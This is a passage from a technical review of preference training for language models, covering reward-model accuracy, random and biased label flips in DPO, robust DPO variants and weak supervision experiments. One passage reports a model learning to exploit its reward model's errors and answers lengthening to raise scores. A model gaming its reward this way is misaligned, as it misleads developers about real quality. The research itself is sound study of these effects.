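| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The most accurate reward model scored 18.8 points higher on RewardBench than the least accurate but produced a slightly worse language model. Making the reward model larger without changing its labels raised the GSM8K score by 5 points but the average by only 0.6. Although this study makes the strongest case for accurate judgments, these results are some of the best evidence that better judgments may not help much.

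The reward models did differ on an easier task, best-of-N sampling. In this task, a language model writes several answers to a question and the reward model picks one, with no further training. All three improved reward models scored 1.4 to 4.2 points higher than the original.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) later found the same contrast on a larger scale. They built *RewardBench 2*, a harder test in which a reward model usually has to find the one right response among four. They then had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. The correlation between a reward model's score on the test and the quality of the answers it picked was 0.87.

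The results were different when they used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Low test scores somewhat predicted poor results. But among reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5, higher accuracy made little difference, and the trained models all performed about as well as the DPO version of Tülu 3, which averaged 60.3 on nine benchmarks, compared with 54.1 before preference training.

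Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the model being trained. They had been built on a different starting model from the one in training, such as Llama Instruct instead of Tülu's SFT model. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the top scorer.

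These results suggest that how accurate a judge needs to be depends on how it is used. An UltraFeedback-style pipeline uses a judge to pick the best of four candidates, which is best-of-N sampling with a small N, so a more accurate judge should improve the chosen responses. The same judge may need only moderate accuracy to provide scores during reinforcement learning.

The weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the trained model's performance may partly reflect how researchers measure accuracy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the best reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3. Accuracy on a multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation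 in the trained models' performance, while accuracy on a new test of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. A reward model's accuracy may matter much more on the kind of question the language model will face than on other questions.

A weak reward model can also have flaws that an accuracy score does not measure. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher. On coding, the choice of reward model changed the results by less than 1%.

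None of these studies varies label accuracy alone. Their reward models differ in size, starting model, training data and settings, and a reward model can be more or less accurate than the labels it learned from.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks responses. Reinforcement learning also needs the scores to differ enough, and it needs them to differ among the responses that the language model actually writes. They measure this with the reward variance,

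$$\text{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses from the language model to prompt $x$. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least of the order of the variance to the power of $-1/3$. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. The bound holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's own scores.

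A small example shows how a less accurate reward model can win. Suppose a language model writes good, mediocre and poor answers equally often and never writes gibberish:

| Answer | True reward | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.98 | −0.2 |
| Poor | 0 | 0.96 | 0.0 |
| Gibberish | −1 | −1.00 | −1.0 |

Reward model A ranks every answer correctly, but nearly all of its score range separates gibberish from the other answers. Reward model B wrongly scores the mediocre answer below the poor one. An update changes each answer's log-probability, before rescaling, by the answer's current probability times the difference between its score and the average score. One such update raises the average true reward from 0.5 to 0.502 with A and to 0.559 with B. Training on the true rewards would raise it to 0.555, slightly less than with B.

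Razin and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They treated a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth and used it to label all the preference pairs. They trained five reward models on these pairs, varying the share of pairs that the language model had written itself. The rest came from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six.

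| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on own responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version of ArmoRM improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models did better than ArmoRM itself. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy alone correlated negatively with it. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them designed to be accurate and unhelpful, so the negative correlation may not hold in general. A measure that combined variance and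 accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy also becomes more important in longer runs. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may then fall as the language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors. In a second experiment with public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but that rise did not carry over to the true reward.

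The five trained reward models are the most informative evidence on whether better responses or better labels matter more. ArmoRM labelled every pair, so all the labels were correct by the standard of the experiment, and only the responses differed. Reward models trained on the language model's own responses judged those responses more accurately and separated them more clearly. Razin and colleagues report that reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback responses but not on the language model's own tended to be less effective for training it. The responses in preference pairs therefore matter even when the language model never trains on them.

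Some wrong judgments are also more harmful than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a simplified language model with a single prompt and sort reward errors into three kinds:

- **Harmful errors** give a bad response too high a score, which attracts the language model to it or slows its progress elsewhere.
- **Benign errors** concern responses that the language model almost never writes, or responses that score below its current average despite the error.
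- **Beneficial errors** give a mediocre response too low a score. Otherwise, a common mediocre response can attract so much probability that the language model takes very long to find a better one.

Reward model B in the example makes a beneficial error. Shang and colleagues also built versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. These versions usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy, though the correlation was still weak in some cases. On this view, a team that pays to correct labels would benefit most from correcting those that favor bad responses its model often writes.

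### DPO with unreliable judges

In all of these experiments, the judges were at least fairly competent. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, asked what happens when people have to supervise tasks that are too hard for them. They simulated this by letting small models supervise larger ones on school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following:

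1. A small model learned from correct examples and then wrote example answers to new prompts, some of them wrong.
2. A second copy of the small model learned to compare answers and served as the judge.
3. A larger model went through SFT on the small model's examples.
4. The larger model wrote pairs of answers, the judge labelled them, and the larger model trained on them with DPO. This step was repeated for several rounds.

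SFT worked fairly well, and the larger models became more accurate than the small models whose answers they were trained on. DPO then improved the larger models little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse.

To test whether the labels were the problem, Ye and colleagues replaced the judge on the mathematics task with one that checked answers against the correct solutions. With this judge, DPO did improve the model, even though it started from the same flawed SFT model. This is some of the clearest evidence that labels matter under DPO, because the model being trained generated the responses in both cases. DPO helped more when the SFT data was also reliable.

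Using fewer but more reliable labels helped as well. When a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one, one round of DPO on all the labels gave an accuracy of 32% on GSM8K. Training only on the 15% of labels about which the judge was most confident gave 36%. (Confident labels probably also come from pairs with wider gaps, so accuracy may not be the whole reason.)

In DPO, $\beta$ controls how strongly training resists drift from the reference model. A small $\beta$ worked best when the labels were correct, because the model had a lot to unlearn. With unreliable labels, a small $\beta$ let the model learn the judge's mistakes, but a large one prevented the changes it needed.

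The judge and the writer of the SFT examples came from the same small model, which may have made the labels especially harmful. The larger model had copied some of the small model's mistakes, and the judge probably favored many of them. In the theorem by Geng and colleagues, wrong labels hurt when they reinforce the student's existing mistakes. Versions of DPO designed for random label errors did little better, presumably because these errors were systematic.

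Ye and colleagues propose using the same judge in another way. In iterative label refinement, the judge's comparisons correct the SFT examples:

1. Split the SFT examples in half and train one model on each half.
2. Let each model answer the prompts from the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing example.
4. Replace examples where the judge prefers the new answer, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the most confident choices.
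5. Train a new model from scratch on the revised examples.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with the 2-billion-parameter supervisor and the 7-billion-parameter student.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO on new answers compared with the SFT examples | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| DPO adjusted for random label errors (cDPO) | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
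| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

So the unreliable labels contained useful information, but DPO did not use it. Replacing examples without using the judge made the models worse on every task, which confirms that the judge's choices helped. Ye and colleagues did not test a reward model with PPO, so it is unknown whether that approach would have made better use of the same labels.

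The researchers repeated the experiment with online workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. One worker explained a "random forest", a method in machine learning, as an unmapped forest, and a later comparison replaced this with the model's correct explanation. After SFT on the workers' answers, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model improved more over two rounds with label refinement than with DPO.

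DPO still had some success here. With a small $\beta$, it improved the model quickly at first and then stalled, and with a large $\beta$ it improved the model slowly. Ye and colleagues note that this pattern resembles their simulations with poor examples and a reliable judge. The workers could apparently still compare answers fairly well when they had too little time to write good ones.

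## How much training loses when labels are wrong at random

The judge in the experiments by Ye and colleagues probably made many of the same mistakes as the student. Random mistakes are easier to study, because a researcher can add them to an existing dataset by reversing each label with a fixed probability, called the flip rate. The responses stay the same, so any drop in the trained model's quality comes from the labels. If random flips do little harm, a team with a passable judge should spend its money on better responses.

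### What flips do to the average update

At the start of DPO training, every pair has the same weight of one half. A wrong label therefore pushes the model exactly as hard as the right label would have, but in the opposite direction. If $g$ is the average update with correct labels and a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the average update becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g - \varepsilon\,g = (1-2\varepsilon)\,g.$$

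With 20% of the labels reversed, the average update points the same way at 60% of its strength.

A higher learning rate could make up for a smaller average update, but the updates from single pairs also vary a lot, and flipped labels don't reduce this variation. Averaging over $n$ pairs shrinks it by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are flipped, a team needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs for the same precision. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for a simplified language model and a corrected version of DPO.

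The last column of the table gives the formula's result for the 61,100 training pairs of the standard UltraFeedback set, assuming all its labels were right to begin with.

| Flip rate | Strength of the average update | Pairs needed | Clean pairs that 61,100 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1× | 61,100 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6× | 39,100 |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8× | 22,000 |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3× | 9,800 |
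| 40% | 20% | 25× | 2,400 |
| 45% | 10% | 100× | 600 |

By this measure, cutting a judge's error rate from 20% to 10% helps as much as collecting 1.8 times as many pairs, and cutting it from 40% to 30% helps as much as collecting four times as many.

Repeated votes are inefficient under the same assumptions. If a judge errs 20% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three votes errs 10.4% of the time. Using three votes triples the cost of judging each pair but reduces the number of pairs needed by a factor of only 1.7. When judging makes up nearly the whole cost, as it did for Banerjee and colleagues, a team with enough prompts would do better to judge three times as many pairs once each.

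Extra pairs don't always help, though. If a model learns nearly all it can from the first 20,000 pairs in a set of 61,100, reversing a fifth of the set's labels may barely reduce the model's performance.

### Why the better response stays ahead

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and judges prefer the better one 90% of the time. If 20% of the labels are then flipped at random, the better response wins $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$ of the comparisons. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels moves a preference toward one half by $2\varepsilon$ times its distance from one half. The preference in this example moves by $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, while one already close to one half would hardly move.

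If the reference model finds both responses equally likely, DPO with $\beta = 1$ ends up reproducing these percentages, while $\beta = 0.1$ raises the odds to the tenth power:

| Flip rate | Labels favoring the better response | Model picks it at β = 1 | Model picks it at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 74% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 58% | 58% | 96% |
| 45% | 54% | 54% | 83% |
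| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At the common setting of 0.1, flipping labels at random makes almost no difference here until nearly half of them are flipped, and the better response stays ahead at any flip rate below one half.

The example assumes many labels for the same two responses. A real dataset usually has one pair and one label per prompt, so only labels on similar pairs can offset a mistake. A model that trains long enough can also memorize the wrong labels. Liang and colleagues saw signs of this on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries. With 20% of the labels reversed, Mistral 7B had a win rate of 56.8% after one pass through the data and 48.6% after three.

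### Experiments with reversed labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran an early and well-controlled test on summarization and helpful dialogue. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on responses it had generated itself. An 11-billion-parameter reward model provided the ground-truth labels, which the team then corrupted at rates from 5% to 50%. The same reward model also compared the trained model's answers with those of the SFT model.

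Below a flip rate of 30%, raising the rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the SFT model more than half of the time at a flip rate of 45%, but at 50% it lost more often than it won. Random labels don't push the model in any consistent direction, but each one still changes it, so training probably moved the model away from its starting point without improving it.

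The steep fall as the share of wrong labels nears one half matches the arithmetic. Compared with correct labels, training needs 6 times as many pairs when 30% of labels are wrong, 25 times as many at 40%, and 100 times as many at 45%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, repeated the experiment with newer models, adding label flips to TL;DR and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH). They tested DPO and reward models. For the reward models, the SFT model wrote 20 responses to each prompt and the reward model picked one. GPT-5 compared all results with the SFT model's ordinary output, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

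| Model and dataset | DPO, no added flips | DPO, 20% | DPO, 40% | Reward model, no added flips | Reward model, 20% | Reward model, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HH | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TL;DR | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, HH | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TL;DR | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 |

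On average, DPO lost 7.1 points when 20% of the labels were flipped and another 10.0 when the share rose to 40%. The reward models lost 4.4 points and then another 10.1. DPO lost about a quarter of its advantage over the SFT model at 20% and nearly two-thirds at 40%.

These datasets contained wrong labels before anyone flipped any. If a quarter of the labels were already wrong, flipping 20% at random would bring the total to 35%, and flipping 40% would bring it to 45%. The data may therefore have been noisier than the percentages in the column headings.

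The loss also depends on the dataset. Liang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO and reversed 40% of the labels. On UltraFeedback, the win rate fell from 90.6% to 82.7% for Mistral and from 60.5% to 54.0% for Llama 2. (The 90.6% comes from the published Zephyr results, not their own training run.) On TL;DR, the same flip rate lowered the win rate by 13.4 points for Mistral and 21.6 points for Llama 2. The opponents also differed, with the UltraFeedback models compared against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the TL;DR models against the dataset's chosen summaries.

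*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures the effect of wrong labels directly, by comparing DPO models trained on partly flipped labels with one trained on the original labels. The model trained with 10% of labels flipped won 45.9% of its comparisons, and the model trained with 30% flipped won 34.5%.

These results suggest that a better judge would help a team little if 10% of its labels are wrong at random, but a lot if 35% or 40% are. They don't show whether spending the same money on responses would help more, because none of these experiments improved the responses.

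### Training methods that allow for flips

A team can also change the training loss, which costs much less than new labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO, which corrects the ordinary loss for a known flip rate. Let $L$ be the DPO loss with the label as given and $L'$ the loss with the label reversed. The corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

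In the earlier worked example, the model had come to favor the chosen response and the loss was 0.31. With the label reversed, the loss would be 1.31. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the corrected loss is −0.02 if the label is right and 1.65 if it is wrong. Four labels in five are right, so the average is $0.8 \times (-0.02) + 0.2 \times 1.65 = 0.31$, the same loss that clean labels would give. In the two-response example at $\beta = 1$, robust DPO would recover the true preference of 90% instead of settling at 74%.

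The correction is right only on average and does not identify which labels are wrong. It adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the weight of every update, including those in the wrong direction. At a flip rate of 20% this adds 0.33, and at 40% it adds 2. The weight also never falls to zero, so the model keeps widening the difference between two responses however well it has learned the pair. The correction does not recover the information lost to the flips, so robust DPO still needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs.

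Robust DPO matched the score from clean labels on an easy task. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs with clear differences in sentiment and 40% of the labels reversed. Training on clean labels gave a score of 0.99. With the reversed labels, ordinary DPO fell as low as 0.72 during training and reached 0.88 after 1,000 steps, while robust DPO reached 0.99. Applying the same correction to a reward model raised PPO's score from 0.78 to 0.94.

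The developer has to supply the flip rate, which nobody knows for a real dataset. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values on Anthropic's dialogues and kept 10%, which did best on test pairs. Liang and colleagues point out that the correction is exact only if the supplied rate equals the true rate. The loss that Wang and colleagues propose requires only an upper limit on the flip rate. However, their derivation assumes that the better response would always win if there were no errors, so it does not account for honest disagreement between judges.

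*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces Dr. DPO, a method that doesn't require an estimate of the rate of wrong labels. It gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, which are the pairs whose labels contradict the model. By default, it multiplies the usual weight by the probability that the model assigns to the label. In the worked example, it multiplies a correct label's weight of 0.27 by 0.73 and a reversed label's weight of 0.73 by 0.27, so both end up with a weight of about 0.20. But it also gives less weight to correct labels that contradict the model's mistakes.

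Wu and colleagues tested the methods on HH with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table shows how often the trained model agreed with the dataset's labels on test pairs, and how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen response. It includes conservative DPO (cDPO), an older adjustment that makes the model less certain of every label.

| Method | Ranking accuracy, no added flips | Ranking accuracy, 40% | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% |
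|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| Robust DPO | 64.4 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO has the best win rate in both conditions, but oddly its win rate rises by 5 points when 40% of the labels are reversed. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports a smaller rise for its method, whose win rate against clean-label DPO goes from 53.4% at a 10% flip rate to 55.1% at 30%. Random flips can't add information about which response is better, so either these win rates are uncertain by several points or the flips happen to keep the model from training too far.

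Some of the advantage of the corrected methods probably has little to do with flips. In the TL;DR experiments by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B scored 77.3% when trained with robust DPO on data with 40% of labels flipped, but only 72.2% with ordinary DPO and no added flips. IPO, which doesn't correct for flips, scored 86.5% on the same data with no added flips. Ordinary DPO therefore seems to have done badly on this dataset for other reasons, such as pushing the probabilities of the two responses too far apart. A team with noisy labels should try a different loss before it pays for new labels.

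### How often existing labels are in doubt

How much this matters depends on how many labels are wrong in the datasets developers use. Gao and colleagues collected published estimates of the error rate. Most were between about 20% and 40%, whether the labels came from human annotators, language-model judges or reward models.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a reward model to score both responses in every pair of five open datasets. In UltraFeedback, the Tülu 3 data, HelpSteer and ORPO (a general-purpose mixture), the chosen response scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in a dataset of programming tasks, where faults such as syntax errors are easier to see. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports a similar figure from a different reward model, whose scores contradicted the label on 22.9% of 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

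When a label and the reward model disagree, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If both err equally often and independently, a disagreement rate of 22.9% means that each is wrong about 13% of the time. If the reward model is always right, all 22.9% are label errors. By the arithmetic above, making every label correct would then help as much as collecting 1.8 to 3.4 times as many pairs. The true error rate could also be higher, because the label and the reward model still agree when both make the same mistake.

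Djuhera and colleagues then built a new mixture from the five datasets. They kept a pair only if the reward model's ranking matched its label, the prompt was clear and the chosen response scored fairly well. The first version had 37% fewer pairs than the Tülu 3 data. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.2 over 14 benchmarks when trained on it, against 54.0 with the Tülu 3 data, and Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 60.5 against 59.6. Since the filter changed the prompts and responses as well as the labels, the result is weak evidence about the effect of label errors alone. The team also found that filtering by reward alone was not enough.

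### How real errors differ from random flips

Experiments that flip labels at random might exaggerate the harm of ordinary labeling mistakes. Random flips affect every pair with the same probability, while judges make most of their mistakes on pairs of similar quality. Suppose half of the pairs in a dataset have a reward difference of 4 and the other half a difference of 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge mislabels 2% of the pairs with the large difference and 38% of those with the small one, or about 20% overall. These mistakes lower the average reward of the chosen responses by 0.13, because most of them swap two responses of nearly equal quality. Random flips at the same overall rate lower it by 0.44.

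The evidence for this is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. Gao and colleagues also simulated errors that were more common on close pairs, and found no significant difference in harm at the same overall error rate. One possible reason is that the DPO loss does not include the true quality difference, so a wrong label on a close pair can change the model as much as a wrong label on any other pair.

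The two kinds of error did differ in how easily the team could remove them. Gao and colleagues dropped every pair whose two responses had similar rewards. This removed more than half of the data, yet it improved the trained model when errors were concentrated on close pairs. It didn't help against random flips, because the remaining pairs had the same share of wrong labels as before. (The filter used the reward model that defined the truth, so a real team should expect a smaller benefit.)

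A gentler option is to keep close pairs but give them less weight. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) replaces each yes-or-no label with a probability $\hat p$ that the response is better, and scales the update by $2\hat p - 1$. This is the same factor as $1 - 2\varepsilon$, where the chance of a wrong label, $\varepsilon$, is $1 - \hat p$. A pair at 95% keeps roughly nine-tenths of its weight, and one at 55% keeps a tenth. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, this weighting raised a small PaLM 2 model's win rate against a larger one from 86.2% with ordinary DPO to 88.9%.

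Errors that all point one way are more dangerous. Suppose the longer response is better in half of the pairs, and compare a judge that errs at random with one whose every mistake favors the longer response:

| Judge's errors | Correct labels overall | Correct where the longer response is better | Correct where the shorter response is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 20%, all favoring length | 80% | 100% | 60% |
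| 30%, random | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 30%, all favoring length | 70% | 100% | 40% |

In the last row, most labels are wrong on the pairs where the shorter response is better. A model trained on this data learns to prefer the longer response even when it is worse, although 70% of all labels are right. If the errors were random, the model would still learn the right preference at any error rate below 50%. More data makes the problem worse because the model learns the bias more precisely. Repeated votes by the same judge don't remove the bias. A judge that favors one generator's style makes the same kind of one-sided error.

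*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tests a milder version of this, with flip probabilities that depend on features of the pair such as length. DPO deteriorated quickly as flips became more common, and robust DPO held up only moderately well. A method that estimated a separate flip probability for each pair was steadier. Wang and colleagues show that their loss can also handle flip rates that vary between pairs, if every pair's rate is below one half. The length-biased judge in the last row fails that condition because it mislabels 60% of pairs where the shorter response is better.

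## Experiments that change the labels and the responses separately

The flip experiments change only the labels, while Pan and colleagues changed the responses and kept every label correct by their reward model's standard. Comparing the two sets of results doesn't show which improvement a team should pay for, because the studies used different prompts, models and benchmarks. A direct comparison has to vary both the labels and the responses within one experiment.

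### What a full comparison would involve

The cleanest design is a grid, with response quality along one side and label accuracy along the other:

1. Fix the prompts, the starting model and the number of pairs.
2. For every prompt, prepare one pair of weak responses, one of middling responses and one of strong responses, all with about the same gap.
3. Find the right label for every pair with the best standard available, such as a checkable answer or a panel of experts.
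4. Make four copies of each dataset, with 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of the labels correct. The pairs are identical in all four, so changing the labels can't change which responses are in the data.
5. Train on each of the 12 datasets with several random seeds. Tune $\beta$ every time, because Ye and colleagues found that the best value depends on how reliable the labels are.
6. Test the models on benchmarks that don't rely on the judge behind the labels.

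Flipping labels at random is the easiest way to carry out step 4, but a second version should use real judges of different ability, whose mistakes are not random. A company that trains such models could afford the computation. DPO on the full Tülu 3 data took 10 hours on eight GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter model, so 12 datasets with three seeds each would take 2,880 GPU-hours, not counting any tuning.

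The results would then have to be compared at roughly equal cost. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues reported for 105,000 pairs, replacing the 8-billion-parameter writer with the 32-billion-parameter one would add about $77, and each extra vote by the judge would add about $33. The stronger writer with one vote per pair (about $126) could therefore be compared with the weaker writer with three votes (about $115).

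A grid also shows whether the two improvements add up. Suppose it produced these invented benchmark averages:

| | Passable labels | Better labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weak responses | 60 | 62 |
| Strong responses | 63 | 64 |

A team that improved its labels first would credit them with 2 of the 4 points gained from improving both labels and responses, but a team that improved its responses first would credit the labels with only 1. Most published experiments vary only the labels or only the responses, so they don't show that the order changes the credit.

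### New labels for the same responses

The Tülu 3 team had five language models judge the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, then trained a model with DPO on each judge's preferences.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o Mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 64.4 | 64.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.1 | 56.0 | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
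| PopQA | 30.1 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 30.4 | 30.2 |
| BigBench-Hard | 66.3 | 67.4 | 66.4 | 66.2 | 66.6 |
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 85.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 80.7 | 80.8 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K | 75.3 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| DROP | 62.7 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 60.7 | 62.1 |
| MATH | 20.3 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 20.1 |
| IFEval | 60.4 | 59.0 | 59.9 | 60.1 | 58.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 20.6 | 21.5 | 20.6 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
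| Safety | 62.7 | 62.8 | 62.2 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| **Average** | 57.3 | 57.2 | 57.0 | 56.9 | 56.6 |

The averages are within 0.7 points of each other. Llama 3.1 70B has the lowest average but the best score on HumanEval+, a coding test. The largest difference is 2.9 points, on AlpacaEval 2.

All five judges are capable, so the result doesn't show much about replacing a poor judge with a good one. Ye and colleagues did that on mathematics problems, and DPO, which had barely helped with the poor judge, began to help.

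The Tülu 3 comparison also changes more than the labels, because in this pipeline the judge picks the chosen response out of four. Two judges pick the same winner only if they agree on all three comparisons between that response and the others. If they agree on 80% of comparisons and their disagreements are independent, they pick the same winner for 51% of prompts. Real judges disagree mostly when responses are similar in quality, so they probably pick the same winner more often than that, but a new judge can still replace many of the chosen responses.

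Geng and colleagues changed only the labels. They took their best size-rule dataset, which pairs responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, and had GPT-4o choose the preferred response in each pair. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. The student averaged 63.4 when trained on the size rule's labels and 62.9 when trained on GPT-4o's.

The average score changed little, but scores on individual benchmarks changed more. GPT-4o's labels raised the TruthfulQA score from 57.7 to 62.4 but lowered the MATH score from 42.6 to 40.6. They also lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score, which Geng and colleagues think is due to GPT-4o's preference for long answers. The student trained on its labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length.

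Without an independent check of the disputed pairs, nobody can tell whether GPT-4o's labels were more accurate. Even if GPT-4o was right every time, the dataset may have been large enough to hide the benefit. If 19.5% of the labels on 264,806 pairs are wrong at random, the pairs are worth about 98,500 clean ones by the earlier arithmetic, and the student may not have been able to use more than that.

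In the same team's experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, reversing every label lowered the score by only 1.1 points, so correcting a few labels would probably not add much in that setting.

Human labels do not always produce a better model either. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, a model with at most half a billion parameters was trained on 30% of the human labels in HH-RLHF and then labelled the remaining pairs. Larger models trained on its labels did better than those trained on the human labels for the same pairs on the harmlessness data and the full dataset, but not on the helpfulness data. The small model may have averaged out individual annotators' mistakes.

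This evidence has some weaknesses. Each result comes from a single run, and the reward model that graded the results may share the small model's preferences. The labels also determined which responses the larger models imitated in SFT before DPO. Training on only the 30% of pairs that the small model labeled most confidently worked best, but this filter changes the responses as well as the labels.

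### Different ways of scoring

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the judging, the response pairs and the prompts one at a time. Their student was again the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3. They collected responses from the student and 16 other open models, had a judge score them from 0 to 9, and trained with DPO on 30,000 pairs per run.

The first experiment compared six ways of asking the judge for scores, and later experiments repeated the comparison with another judge and with other prompts. The table shows averages over five benchmarks. The student scored 34.03 before DPO.

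| What the judge does | Llama 3.1 70B, ShareGPT prompts | Qwen 2.5 72B, ShareGPT prompts | Llama 3.1 70B, UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores one response at a time | 43.45 | 43.42 | 42.66 |
| Scores two together | 41.47 | 41.27 | 41.70 |
| Two, with guidelines | 41.30 | 41.79 | 41.19 |
| Two, with an explanation | 41.75 | 41.90 | 40.74 |
| Two, with guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 | 41.04 | 41.93 |
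| Two, with a detailed checklist | 40.33 | 40.81 | 40.51 |

(The paper prints 40.04 instead of 41.04 in the middle column, but the five benchmark scores average 41.04.)

Even the worst method produced two-thirds of the best method's gain. Scoring one response at a time came first in all three setups, and the checklist came last. The ranking of the other four methods varies between columns, so differences of up to about a point are probably noise.

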